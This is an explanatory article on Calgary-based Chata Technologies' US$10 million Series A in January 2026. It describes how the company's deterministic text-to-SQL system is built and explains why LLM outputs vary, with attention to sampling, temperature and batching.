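# Chata Technologies' Series A and the case for deterministic AI in finance

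## The January 2026 funding round and the company

On 21 January 2026, Chata Technologies, a software company in Calgary, Canada, announced that it had closed a Series A funding round of US$10 million (C$13.8 million). The company, better known as Chata.ai, sells software that lets office workers query a company's database in ordinary English. Many firms now sell similar software, but Chata pitches its system to the financial industry as *deterministic*, meaning that the same question always produces the same answer unless someone changes the system or the data. Determinism does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

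A Series A is usually a young company's first large sale of shares to professional investors. It follows one or more smaller "seed" rounds, which pay for building a product, and much of the Series A money tends to go into selling that product more widely. In *Chata Technologies raises US$10M for AI analytics tools*, published by the Canadian business site The Logic, Hemmadi (2026) reported that the round was all equity, so the investors received shares and Chata took on no debt.

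Two of the investors were new. 7RIDGE, a private markets asset manager in London, buys stakes in companies that are not listed on an exchange and concentrates on technology for financial services. Izou Partners is an investment firm in Chicago. Existing shareholders also invested, including the founder and chief executive, Kelly Cherniwchan, according to BetaKit's *Chata Technologies closes $10-million USD Series A to scale deterministic AI model*. BetaKit also reported that Jeremie Bacon, a partner at Izou, was joining Chata's board. The coverage did not give the company's valuation or say how much of the US$10 million each investor contributed.

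Cherniwchan told Hemmadi that the money would go into sales and marketing and into expanding the staff of 42 by up to two-thirds, to about 70. Chata's target markets are traditional finance, decentralized finance (DeFi) and "wealthtech". DeFi is lending and trading that runs through programs on a blockchain without a bank or broker. Wealthtech is software for people who manage other people's savings. Hemmadi wrote that firms in all three markets already use Chata's tools, mostly to set up automatic alerts and reports on things like trades, customers or revenue.

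### Databases, SQL and language models

Most companies keep their business records in relational databases, which store data in linked tables, such as one for customers, one for products and one for sales. The *schema* describes the tables, their columns and the links between them, but contains none of the data. To get a figure from the database, someone writes a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases. Few people outside technical teams can do this, so a manager who wants a number often has to ask an analyst and wait.

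Software that translates the manager's question into SQL automatically goes by the name *text-to-SQL*. An example from Chata's early days, which Private Capital Journal printed in 2017, was "what were my sales over the past three months for Product A". For somebody asking in November 2017, a translation might look like this:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM sales
WHERE product = 'Product A'
  AND sale_date >= '2017-08-01'
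  AND sale_date <  '2017-11-01';
```

This query reflects several decisions about what the question means. "Sales" means money rather than units, and "the past three months" means the last three complete calendar months rather than the ninety days up to today. The database doesn't check these choices. It runs whatever query it receives, and this one will return the same total every time if the data is unchanged. The difficult part is translating the question into a query, and nearly all of the commercial argument about Chata is about that step.

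Many newer products hand the translation to a *large language model* (LLM), a general-purpose model that has learned from very large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. An LLM writes its output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of likely candidates. *Businesses look to NL2SQL software to query exploding data volumes* (Ricadela, 2025), written for the database company Oracle, describes tools of this kind, which use generative AI to turn typed or spoken business questions into SQL. The choice of tokens is often partly random, so the same question can produce different queries at different times, and therefore different totals. An LLM can also *hallucinate*, or produce plausible output that the data or sources do not support.

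Chata's system also includes a language model, but a small one that the company builds separately for each customer from that customer's schema.

### From bookkeeping to blockchains

Chata turned to banks and exchanges fairly late in its history. In 2017 it raised $2.5 million (presumably Canadian) from local private investors, Private Capital Journal reported, and was about to show its software at a conference for users of QuickBooks, the accounting program. The software was meant first for accountants and bookkeepers, who would type a question and get an answer from their QuickBooks Online data without exporting anything to a spreadsheet. It came out at the beginning of 2018 as Chata.ai and also connected to the accounting packages Xero and Sage and the payments company Stripe.

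Chata raised a second seed round, of C$4.5 million, as it changed its target customers. BetaKit reported that after the launch the team had come to think its technology could be useful beyond accounting. The new product, Data Messenger, was a widget that other software companies could embed in their programs so that users could query the data without leaving the program. Chata did not name the investors at first. It later disclosed two, Bluesky Equities and Prairie Merchant Corporation, and said that neither had led the round.

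By March 2021, Chata's flagship was AutoQL, the text-to-SQL product it still sells. Amii (2021), an artificial intelligence institute in Alberta, described it that way when two of Chata's staff spoke at one of its events. At first, AutoQL was another product meant to be embedded in other software, and Chata connected it to other companies' platforms. *Announcing our Integration with Chata* (Akshay, 2022) describes a link with the Vertica database, and Chata also brought AutoQL to Microsoft's Azure cloud.

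Chata also received public research money alongside its private rounds. Canada's Industrial Research Assistance Program, which supports firms developing new technology, signed at least three agreements with the company. The first, National Research Council Canada's *CURT*, provided C$170,000 from 2020 to 2021 to develop a text-generating model whose output people could control. The second, *Knowledge Aware Language Models (KALM) for Natural Language Interfaces (NLI)*, provided C$465,000 for work on language models that let non-technical staff query company data. The third, *Knowledge-Aware Computer Efficient Agents*, was worth C$320,000 and ran from November 2024 to the end of 2025, a few weeks before the Series A. According to its project description, ambiguities in natural language often lead to inaccurate interpretations. Chata's product depends on interpreting users' questions correctly.

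Chata has also changed how it describes its technology. A profile on a local jobs site, Built In Calgary's *Chata.ai*, is written in the company's voice and refers to "our generative AI technology". Punjani used nearly the same phrase in *Chata.AI Case Study*, a summary for the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, though ChatGPT wrote that summary and it deserves little weight alone. The 2026 publicity instead presents generative AI as what other companies sell. Chata has not necessarily replaced its technology, because a model that writes queries is generative in the plain sense and can still be deterministic if it writes the same query every time. Buyers should probably not assume that the two labels describe wholly different kinds of technology.

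Chata's blockchain business centres on the Canton Network. Canton is a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in step, and financial institutions can use it to deal with one another while keeping the details private. According to Ledger Insights' *Canton developer Digital Asset raises $355 million funding led by a16z crypto*, many traditional institutions have come to Canton for its privacy and because it connects blockchain platforms they had built separately. One of these platforms, run by the financial technology company Broadridge for short-term lending against securities, processes more than $7 trillion in transactions a month. Canton Network's directory lists Chata as a validator, a participant that runs the network's software and confirms transactions, and as a supplier of analytics to other participants.

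7RIDGE is also an investor in Canton through Digital Asset, the company that created it. It was first one of two investors in a round of more than US$120 million. Digital Asset (2021) announced that round along with the appointment of two 7RIDGE people to its board, including Veronica Augustsson, the partner who speaks for 7RIDGE about Chata. She may have left the board since. 7RIDGE invested again in the US$135 million round that Digital Asset (2025) announced, and in a US$355 million round in June 2026, five months after the Chata deal. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm for the lead investor, listed 7RIDGE among the investors in the 2026 round.

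This is not improper. Investors like to own companies that are useful to each other, and a financial network is worth more if its members can easily find out what is happening on it. But 7RIDGE had a reason to back Chata beyond a judgement that deterministic text-to-SQL is better than the alternatives, which makes its investment weaker evidence for that judgement.

### Customers and news since January

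Chata's customers are hard to identify. *Chata.ai*, a 2026 note by the Info-Tech analysts Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, is the longest outside description of the company. It lists deployments in financial services, banking, supply chain, railway operations, government and healthcare, but names no customers. Chata's own sales sheet for AutoQL includes a testimonial from an unnamed retailer. The company also still sells outside finance. The trucking association AMTA lists Chata's software as a way for dispatchers to spot delays as they happen and bill for waiting time.

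Cuspera's *AutoQL Overview*, an undated page on a site that aggregates software information, also mentions a partnership with SCCG Management on analytics for the gaming industry and "Awardable" status in a marketplace where the US military looks for AI suppliers. That status makes a product eligible for purchase but doesn't show that anyone has bought it.

Very little else has become public since the round. As of early December 2026, there are no prominent reports of a new named customer, a senior hire or further funding, and no public count of how many of the 28 possible jobs Chata has filled. Eleven months without such news is weak evidence about how a private company of this size is doing, partly because banks often forbid their suppliers to name them as customers.

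### Where the records disagree

Sources give three different founding years for Chata. Private Capital Journal gave 2011 in its report on the 2017 raise. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov give 2016, as do Built In Calgary and Preqin's investment database entry, *Chata Technologies Inc*. BetaKit reported in its article on the second seed round that Chata launched in 2017. The two later dates are consistent if Cherniwchan set up the company in 2016 and it started trading the following year. The 2011 date is the oldest on record, but only Private Capital Journal gives it, and it could be a mistake or refer to an earlier venture.

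Chata's total funding is less clear, apparently because of a currency error. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov give the total as "$27 million including pre-seed" in one place, and as US$13 million plus the US$10 million Series A, or US$23 million, in another. Conversion doesn't explain the difference, since US$23 million is almost C$32 million at the exchange rate implied by the round's own two figures, 1.38 Canadian dollars to the US dollar. But if the $27 million is in Canadian dollars, subtracting the C$13.8 million Series A leaves C$13.2 million, and the "US$13 million" is probably that amount mislabelled as US dollars.

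On that reading, Chata has raised about C$27 million in total, a little under US$20 million. The two seed rounds reported in the news account for only C$7 million. ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Chata Raise?* lists a total of US$10 million from a single round, which omits everything raised before 2026.

Sources disagree about who led the round. Fintech.ca's *Calgary-Based Chata.ai Raises US$10M To Bring Precision AI to Financial Analytics* (2026) and Calgary.Tech's *Chata.ai Raises US$10M To Scale Precision AI for Finance* (2026) both reported that 7RIDGE led and Izou participated, but the two sites share a publisher and so count as one source. BetaKit described major investments from both firms without saying that either led, and Preqin lists them as co-leaders. A lead investor normally negotiates the price and often takes a board seat, but the only new board seat mentioned in the coverage went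 to Izou, so it is safer to describe the firms as two major investors.

### The investors' case

Augustsson justified the deal by arguing that people in financial markets cannot get trusted data in real time without going through a technical team. She called Chata's model "a commercial game-changer" for its scalability and audit trail. Calgary Tech Journal's *Calgary's Chata raises $10M to tackle AI's 'black box' problem in finance* reports that Bacon's reasons were cost and trust. In Bacon's view, Chata solves both problems and lets finance teams use their data without first building a large infrastructure. Cherniwchan warned of the legal risk of generative systems, telling Hemmadi "that's a lawsuit" if one writes the wrong query and a client acts on the result.

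All three have invested in the company. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov do not write as investors. They call the design "the right bet for regulated environments", but the diagrams in their note come from Chata, and much of their description follows the company's own. Nobody in this group sets out the argument step by step, but it has six premises, and its conclusion is that a bank or asset manager should prefer Chata to a generative tool for questions about its own data.

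1. **Regulated finance needs identical answers to identical questions.** Cherniwchan's version is that financial professionals cannot afford "likely" answers.

2. **Generative models do not give identical answers.** They predict a most likely response, in BetaKit's explanation, and the response can change when the input has not.

3. **Chata's system does.** The company's figure is 100 percent consistency.

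4. **This removes hallucination.** Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov argue that a system which runs defined logic on actual data has no means of making up a figure. The premise carries more than the one before it, since a system that misreads a question in the same way every time is also perfectly consistent.

5. **It leaves an audit trail**, a record that lets someone reconstruct later how the system arrived at a figure. Chata logs every query, according to Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, and a compliance team can reproduce any result on demand.

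6. **It costs far less.** Chata's models run on CPUs, the ordinary processors in any office server, and do without the GPUs that large language models usually need. The company puts its running costs at about 0.2% of those of a comparable generative system. Its profile in a French trade directory, Numeum's *Chata.ai*, has the same claim the other way round, as "up to 99.8% lower cost". Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov note that the figure is the vendor's own and that nobody independent has verified it.

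## How Chata turns a question into a database query

Chata does most of its work before any user asks a question, by building a language model for one customer's database. That customer's staff then ask the model their questions. Every public description of the process comes from Chata, from companies that sell or connect to its product, or from Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, who relied partly on Chata's diagrams. The descriptions mostly agree on the outline but leave out many details. Published research on similar systems fills some of the gaps.

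A small invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a broker keeps its trades in a table named `trades`:

| client | trade_date | settlement_date | amount | status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Fund | 2026-09-30 | 2026-10-01 | 250,000 | settled |
| Birch Capital | 2026-10-07 | 2026-10-08 | 320,000 | settled |
| Alder Fund | 2026-10-14 | 2026-10-15 | 600,000 | settled |
| Alder Fund | 2026-10-21 | 2026-10-22 | 90,000 | failed |
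| Alder Fund | 2026-10-30 | 2026-11-02 | 150,000 | settled |

The trade date is the day the two sides agree on a deal. Money and securities change hands on the settlement date, which here is one business day later. A trade fails if one side does not deliver on that date.

### Generating the training data

According to Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov, the process starts from two inputs. The first is the schema, which here contains the names of the five columns and the type of data in each. From the schema alone, a program can work out that `amount` holds numbers, which it can add up, and that `trade_date` holds dates. The schema doesn't show that the broker's staff say "volume" for the sum of the amounts, or "fails" for trades with the status "failed". That kind of knowledge is in the second input, the Chata Logic Layer, the company's own store of business vocabulary and rules.

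A corpus generator combines the two inputs and writes a large number of questions, each with the matching database query. (A corpus is a body of text used for training.) Chata has not published its generator, but a university project worked from much the same starting point and described its method in detail. Weir, Crotty and colleagues (2019), in *DBPal*, paired templates for English questions with templates for SQL. For the trades table, one such pair might look like this:

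```
English:  {show me | what is} the total {number column} by {text column}
SQL:      SELECT {text column}, SUM({number column})
          FROM trades GROUP BY {text column}
```

Filling in the slots produces questions such as "what is the total amount by client" and "show me the total amount by status", each paired with a matching query. DBPal then varies the wording by replacing words using a collection of more than 220 million paraphrase pairs. It also drops words at random so that the model can handle "patients with flu" as well as "patients diagnosed with flu". *An End-to-end Neural Natural Language Interface for Databases* (2018), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the size of the first batch as one to two million question-query pairs for a single schema.

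Generating every possible pair would overrepresent templates with more slots. A template with three slots and ten options for each yields 1,000 pairs, while a template with one such slot yields ten. The training data would then contain the first pattern a hundred times as often, and the model would favour it when the right pattern was unclear. Weir and colleagues therefore balanced how many pairs each template contributed. Chata must have met the same problem, but it hasn't explained how it handles it.

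It is also unclear how much of Chata's process is automated. The company's help page *Training Data Generation* describes the work as semi-automated and mentions software that scrapes text for professional jargon. Chata's staff presumably still enter or correct some vocabulary by hand, since facts like the broker's meaning of "volume" may not appear in any text a program could scrape.

### Training the model

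Chata next trains the customer's model on this corpus. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov describe the method as compositional learning. The model learns to break a complicated question into parts and reassemble them into a query. If the corpus contains "total amount by client" and "failed trades in October", the model should be able to translate "total amount of failed trades by client in October", even if no example combined them.

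Many simple chatbots sort each question into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as checking a balance, and run the query that a programmer wrote for that intent. AutoQL instead composes new SQL for each question, without classifying intents, according to Chata's overview, *How AutoQL Works*. The queries can join several tables when a question requires it.

Training a separate model for each database takes effort, but each model only has to handle one schema. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of the field, lists unfamiliar schemas among the main obstacles, because many models become much less accurate on tables and column names that were not in their training data. However, Chata cannot reuse a model for another organization and has to update it when the customer reorganizes its tables.

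Vertica's guide to connecting AutoQL to its database describes an AutoQL language model as a few deep learning models. Those are neural networks, large sets of numbers that training adjusts until the outputs match the examples. Somebody at Chata may well have entered in the Logic Layer that "fails" means `status = 'failed'`, but the network never looks up that entry. It learns the connection from question-query pairs that the generator made with the entry, and it can learn it imperfectly. BetaKit wrote that a deterministic model "learns to follow rigid logic based on training data", which is easy to mistake for a description of handwritten rules. "Rigid" fits how the network runs after training, when the numbers stay fixed.

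Hand-written rules are an alternative to a trained network, but they did badly in the DBPal tests. Weir and colleagues used a set of questions about hospital patients, worded in many different ways, and found that a rule-based system called NaLIR translated 15.6% correctly and DBPal 75.9%. A trained network is therefore a reasonable choice for Chata, although nobody can check the translation step by reading through its rules. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov's statement that the system "executes defined logic" is accurate for the finished SQL query, which is exact and readable, but much less so for the network that generates it.

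### One question from start to finish

Suppose someone at the broker types "total amount of settled trades for Alder in October 2026". Chata has not published a record of its models processing a question, so the steps below are reconstructed from its documents and from DBPal.

The first difficulty is the word "Alder", which is not in the schema, so a model trained only on the schema cannot identify it as a client. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov describe a small helper model that handles such value labels, including account names and fund codes, and works only at run time. Here it would match "Alder" to the stored name "Alder Fund". DBPal has a similar component, which replaces the name with a placeholder. The main network translates the question with the placeholder in it, and a final step puts the name back. This lets the broker take on a new client without anyone retraining the model. Chata's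 version probably works similarly.

The rest of the question maps onto the schema piece by piece:

| Part of the question | Part of the query |
|---|---|
| total amount | `SUM(amount)` |
| settled trades | `FROM trades`, `status = 'settled'` |
| for Alder | `client = 'Alder Fund'` |
| in October 2026 | a range of dates in `trade_date` |

Put together, the parts give this query:

```
SELECT SUM(amount)
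FROM trades
WHERE client = 'Alder Fund'
  AND status = 'settled'
  AND trade_date >= '2026-10-01'
  AND trade_date <  '2026-11-01';
```

AutoQL sends the query to the database over a read-only connection, so even a mistaken query cannot change records. The database adds 600,000 and 150,000 and returns 750,000.

"In October" could refer to the trade date or the settlement date. Going by settlement date, the trade of 30 September counts, the trade of 30 October does not, and the total is 850,000. The Logic Layer needs to contain facts like which date the broker usually means. If nobody has added that fact, the model may still use one of the two dates only because the training examples happened to favour it.

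Users get some help noticing such choices. Data Messenger, the chat window where they type their questions, displays an "Interpreted as" statement with each answer, according to the *Data Messenger User Guide*. A user can also lock a filter from that statement, for example on Alder Fund, and AutoQL then applies it to every later question, including those in later sessions if the user chooses. Two colleagues who type the same words can therefore see different totals, although the statement marks locked filters with a lock icon. People who know SQL can inspect the query itself through a menu option, which Vertica notes is off until an administrator grants access.

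### Suggestions and alerts

Chata's *User Experience Enhancing Models* describes four of the auxiliary models that support the main one. One checks references to names and codes, such as "Alder". Another suggests whole questions as the user types, like a search engine's autocomplete. A third detects ambiguous questions and offers similar ones for the user to choose from. If these checks don't establish what the user wants, AutoQL returns no data.

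The remaining model provides a searchable catalogue. A user types a topic and gets a list of what Chata calls "every possible" question containing it. English allows an unlimited number of questions about trades, so if the claim is literally true, the catalogue probably draws on the generated corpus or the templates behind it.

Much of this steers users towards questions that the main model already handles well. So does the user guide, which recommends "by" for grouping results, "total" or "average" for a calculation, and "all" or "list" for a list. These are the kinds of words a template would contain. It's sensible design, and most search tools do something similar, but it means that part of AutoQL's success in daily use comes from people adapting their wording to the system. Chata expects 87 to 95% of queries to succeed, and that figure presumably includes this help.

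A user can also turn a question into an alert, which *Data Alerts Overview* describes as a query that keeps running against the database and notifies someone when a condition holds. The user asks the question once, sets a fixed number or another query's result to compare it with, and chooses when the check runs. Chata's developer page *Data Alerts* gives the example "revenue this week > 10000". The broker might ask for the number of failed trades this week and request a message whenever it exceeds 20.

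According to the *Data Alerts User Guide*, data alerts support only queries that involve dates or times, and the amount in a condition cannot contain a comma or a dollar sign. The documents differ on how many systems one alert can cover. Chata's *FAQs* says users are limited to one data source at a time, while Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov describe composite alerts that combine signals from several. Both could be right if a composite alert queries each system separately and then compares the results.

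Chata's press release on the funding round, *Chata Technologies Inc. Closes $10M USD Series A* (2026), describes users turning queries into "AI workers" that monitor data and automate reports. Judging by the user guides, at least the monitoring is done by a saved question with a condition and a schedule. According to the release, generative AI models and software agents can also call Chata's system directly. A large language model might then converse with the user while AutoQL retrieves the figures.

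### The three-month pilot

New customers begin with a pilot of about three months. According to *Integrator Services*, Chata and the customer first meet for about an hour to agree on a use for the product. The customer then gives Chata access to a database, and Chata's technical team checks whether it can build a model for it. Before the pilot starts, Chata writes a proposal that sets out the pilot's scope and success criteria.

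Chata promises a basic model for one high-priority area of the database in under two weeks. It spends the rest of the first month improving that model and then gives the customer's staff access to it. During the second and third months, the staff test the model and Chata retrains it using their feedback. The customer has to provide someone who knows the database, and the teams usually meet for half an hour a week. Chata's flyer *AutoQL Pilot Process* has the same timetable in outline. Chata extends the model to the whole database only after a successful pilot.

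This timetable suggests that much of AutoQL's quality comes from people learning what a particular company means by its terms. That work continues after launch. Vertica's guide encourages users to report wrong or incomplete answers so that Chata can improve the model. Each retraining produces a somewhat different model, which may translate the same question into a different query.

### Where the customer's data goes

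The sources conflict on whether data leaves the customer's environment, which matters a great deal to banks. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov wrote in 2026 that nothing leaves it at any stage. Chata's undated entry in Numeum's directory says nearly the same about sensitive data. But the company's *FAQs* says that if a user asks how many items Jane Doe bought last month, Chata keeps the name "Jane Doe" in its cloud. Chata also stores users' questions so that the software company offering AutoQL to its customers can see what they ask. Another help page, *Architecture*, confirms that Chata stores names and adds that it refreshes them on a schedule.

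The sources also conflict about hosting. According to *FAQs*, Chata does not currently let customers run AutoQL on their own premises but is working towards it. Yet Vertica's guide, which Akshay announced in July 2022, already gives instructions for installing AutoQL on a customer's own machines, in the cloud or on premises, and lists a Chata-hosted version as the alternative. An undated TELUS marketplace listing, *AutoQL by Chata.ai*, also offers installation on the customer's cloud, where customers can design and manage their models.

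Chata's help site shows only how long ago each page was last edited, which was seven months for *FAQs* and more than two years for *Architecture*. Editing one answer resets the date for the whole page, so a recently edited page can still contain outdated answers, and the dates don't settle the matter. Most likely, Chata sells both a hosted and a self-hosted version, the help pages describe the hosted one, and nobody has updated the answer about customers' own premises.

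Self-hosting doesn't fully resolve the conflict because, in Vertica's account, Chata's team builds and tests the model in Chata's own cloud. *Initial Database Connection*, last edited almost two years earlier, lists three ways for customers to share their database structure: they can let Chata connect to a development database, send a backup of the database, or send its contents as CSV files (plain-text tables). According to the page, Chata trains its models on the schema and not on the data. That may be true in all three cases, but a customer who sends a backup still gives Chata a copy of its records. A bank could avoid this by connecting Chata to a development database filled with made-up records.

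### The research behind the method

Researchers call this task *semantic parsing*, which means translating ordinary sentences into a formal language that a computer can execute. A parser learns from pairs of sentences and translations, which are expensive to have experts write. In 2015 Wang, Berant and Liang proposed a cheaper method, described in *Schema2QA* (2020). Their program generated stiff but unambiguous questions from a database schema, along with the matching formal queries. People then rephrased the questions in more natural English, and the parser trained on the result. *Schema2QA* judged that parsers built this way were not accurate enough, and used a larger variety of templates.

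A more basic limit is that a generator may not produce the questions people want to ask. In a calendar-database experiment reported in *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (Iyer, Konstas and colleagues, 2017), the generator could not have produced 48% of users' questions. Any system trained on generated questions, including Chata's, faces this risk. During the pilot, Chata's staff can reduce it by seeing what users type and extending the generator to match.

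Neural networks entered this work at about the same time. In *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*, Jia and Liang (2016) derived a synchronous grammar, a set of rules that builds a sentence and its translation side by side, from existing examples. They used the grammar to produce new combinations and trained a network on those. Accuracy improved on all three datasets they tried.

DBPal, which needed only a schema to start, is the most similar published system to AutoQL. Its 75.9% on the patient questions was a good result for 2019, but it scored only 55.4% on GeoQuery, a standard set of geography questions, where a network trained on hand-made pairs scored 83.9%. Weir and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap. Many GeoQuery questions need complicated joins or nested queries, which DBPal handled poorly, and some of the other network's training questions were identical to test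 questions except for the names in them. *AutoQA* (2020) later automated the paraphrasing as well, keeping a paraphrase only if the current parser still translated it into the original query. It answered 69.8% of questions correctly on a standard test, 16.4 percentage points more than the best earlier system that had no human examples from the test's subject areas.

The "compositional" part of Chata's method is related to research on *compositional generalisation*, a trained model's ability to combine familiar words in new ways. People do this easily. In an example from Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), anyone who learns an invented adjective like "daxy" can use it at once in any number of sentences. Lake and Baroni tested neural networks with SCAN, a set of simple navigation commands that a network had to turn into sequences of actions. The first test divided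 the commands at random between training and testing. The second required longer sequences than any in training, and the third combined a word with others when the network had learned it only on its own. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks were almost perfect on the first test and did very badly on the other two.

Those were small networks of a type that is now less common, and a more recent result is better, at least on familiar kinds of question. In *GLARE*, Vasu and Mangannavar (2026) built a system that answers plain-language questions about the behaviour of image-recognition software by querying a database. They generated 50,000 question-query pairs from 24 templates and used them to train existing language models further. The best of these models answered about 95% of new questions correctly when the questions followed the familiar templates, compared with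 74.4% for a set of hand-written patterns. Accuracy for the best models was still about 90% on a second database full of unfamiliar object names, but those questions followed the same templates. The marking was also generous by the standards of finance, since a number counted as correct if it was within 1% of the right one.

Neither result transfers directly to AutoQL. Chata designs its training around recombination, and because it knows the customer's schema in advance, it can keep generating examples until few useful combinations are missing. Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov also stress that Chata builds its own model separately rather than adapting a general one, as Vasu and Mangannavar did. Still, the SCAN experiments are a reason for customers to test kinds of questions that the pilot never covered, because a high score on familiar kinds may reveal little about the others.

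Test results could answer much of this, but Chata has no known published evaluation of AutoQL. The nearest thing to a technical presentation is a March 2021 talk in which its vice-president of engineering, Reg Ouellette, and a colleague explained how they automated training data and demonstrated some of the models. Amii hosted the talk, and its summary contains no accuracy figures.

There is no sign of a Chata patent on the method either, although patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so a recent one would not be visible yet. IBM holds a US patent in the area. *Generating training data for a machine learning model that performs text-to-SQL* (Popescu, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) covers a way to derive SQL patterns from a database's values and the links between its tables, and to produce matching sentences for training.

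## What it means for an AI system to be deterministic

A system is deterministic if its output is a function of its inputs in the mathematical sense, so that each combination of inputs has exactly one output. For a text-to-SQL tool, that looks like this:

```
output = f(question, model version, data)
```

Anything that can change the output belongs in the brackets, so the "question" includes the words a user types, any filter the user has locked, and today's date if the words mention "this month".

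A careful claim of determinism lists everything that has to stay fixed. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that runs large language models. The guarantee is identical output for the same prompt and random seed, as long as the model's weights, the sampling settings, the hardware, the software and the way the model is split across processors stay the same. It does not cover a different type of chip or a newer version of the software.

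"The same output" can also mean different things, and for a text-to-SQL tool it helps to separate three levels.

| Level | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Identical bits | Every number the model computes, down to the last binary digit |
| Identical query | The text of the SQL query |
| Identical answer | The figure that the database returns |

Software developers already apply the strictest level to ordinary programs. In a "reproducible build", as Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, explains, anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. Text-to-SQL rarely needs that much. Identical bits guarantee an identical query, and with unchanged data an identical query nearly always returns an identical answer. (One exception is a query for "any ten trades", since SQL lets the database pick different rows each time.)

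It doesn't work the other way round. Suppose a tool answers the earlier question about Alder's settled trades in October with one of these conditions on Monday and the other on Tuesday:

```
status = 'settled'
status <> 'failed'
```

Both queries return 750,000 from the broker's table because every trade in it has either settled or failed. Once the table contains a pending trade for Alder, only the second query counts it, and the totals differ. A test that compared only the totals from the original table would have missed this difference between the queries. Finance teams should therefore probably ask for identical queries. Chata does not specify the level at which its figure of 100 percent consistency applies.

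### Probabilistic models can be deterministic

Chata's publicity treats "deterministic" and "probabilistic" as opposites. Fintech.ca contrasted the company's architecture with "probabilistic, GPU-intensive models", and Bellamkonda and Ikonnikov write that analytics tools built on LLMs "return probabilistic answers".

"Probabilistic" and "deterministic" describe different things. A model is probabilistic if it works with probabilities learned from data. An LLM scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding step then picks a token. If that step always picks the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*, the system is both probabilistic and deterministic. Because any LLM can use greedy decoding, *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) calls it imprecise to describe such models as inherently stochastic, or random.

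Chata's own model is almost certainly probabilistic in this sense, because neural networks that write queries normally score the possible next pieces of a query and choose among them.

### Sampling

Chat services often don't take the likeliest token every time. They draw one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which makes the text more varied. The *temperature* setting controls how often less likely tokens get picked. For three candidate tokens with scores z1, z2 and z3 and a temperature T, the probability of the first is:

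```
p1 = exp(z1/T) / ( exp(z1/T) + exp(z2/T) + exp(z3/T) )
```

Suppose a model is translating the question about Alder, has written the query as far as the date condition, and must now choose a column. To keep things simple, treat each column name as one token, and suppose the model scores `trade_date` at 2, `settlement_date` at 1 and `amount` at 0. The probabilities then depend on the temperature:

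| Temperature | `trade_date` | `settlement_date` | `amount` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

At a temperature of 1, the software draws a number between 0 and 1. It picks `trade_date` if the number is below 0.665, `settlement_date` if it is between 0.665 and 0.910, and `amount` otherwise. About a quarter of the time, the broker would get 850,000, the total by settlement date, instead of 750,000.

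A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually switches to greedy decoding instead. Sampling can also be repeatable, because computers usually take their random numbers from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same *seed*. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the model writes the same text.

### Rounding and other users' requests

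Someone who sets the temperature to zero and sends the same question twice can still get two different answers. The cause is rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the grouping of a sum can change its result:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Computers store these decimals in binary with a limited number of digits and round after every addition, so the errors depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab posted in September 2025, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produces 102 different results.

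An LLM performs a vast number of additions for each token, but this would be harmless if it always performed them in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab argued that the variation mostly doesn't come from GPU cores finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which was a common explanation. The calculations an LLM needs to produce text don't normally use the kind of addition whose order depends on which core finishes first. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got exactly the same result every time.

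The order changes because servers process several users' requests together, in a *batch*. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide the work according to the size of the batch. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. If the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If there are four requests, each processor has enough to do without splitting a sum, so one processor adds a, b, c and d in order, which can change the last digits of the result.

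The server is deterministic from the operator's point of view, since the same batch always gives the same results. But each user's result also depends on other people's requests in the batch, which the user can't see or control.

Thinking Machines Lab points out that servers running on CPUs also have the batching problem. The Fintech.ca report presents Chata's use of CPUs as part of a design that gives repeatable results, but CPUs alone don't guarantee them. A small model may need little enough computing power to run one question at a time, which would avoid the problem. Chata has not published how its servers handle simultaneous questions.

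Most of these tiny differences have no effect on the text, but one can change it when two tokens have nearly equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a list of ingredients, with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". A small rounding difference can reverse their order, so greedy decoding picks "butter". The model then bases its later predictions on a text containing "butter", and the rest of the recipe may change too.

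Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

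*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then repeated them on a busy server. The two outputs for a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but very few tokens matched after it. The query for Alder's trades is well under 100 tokens long, so rounding has fewer chances to change it than to change a page of prose. A near-tie can still occur at any point, for instance between two date columns.

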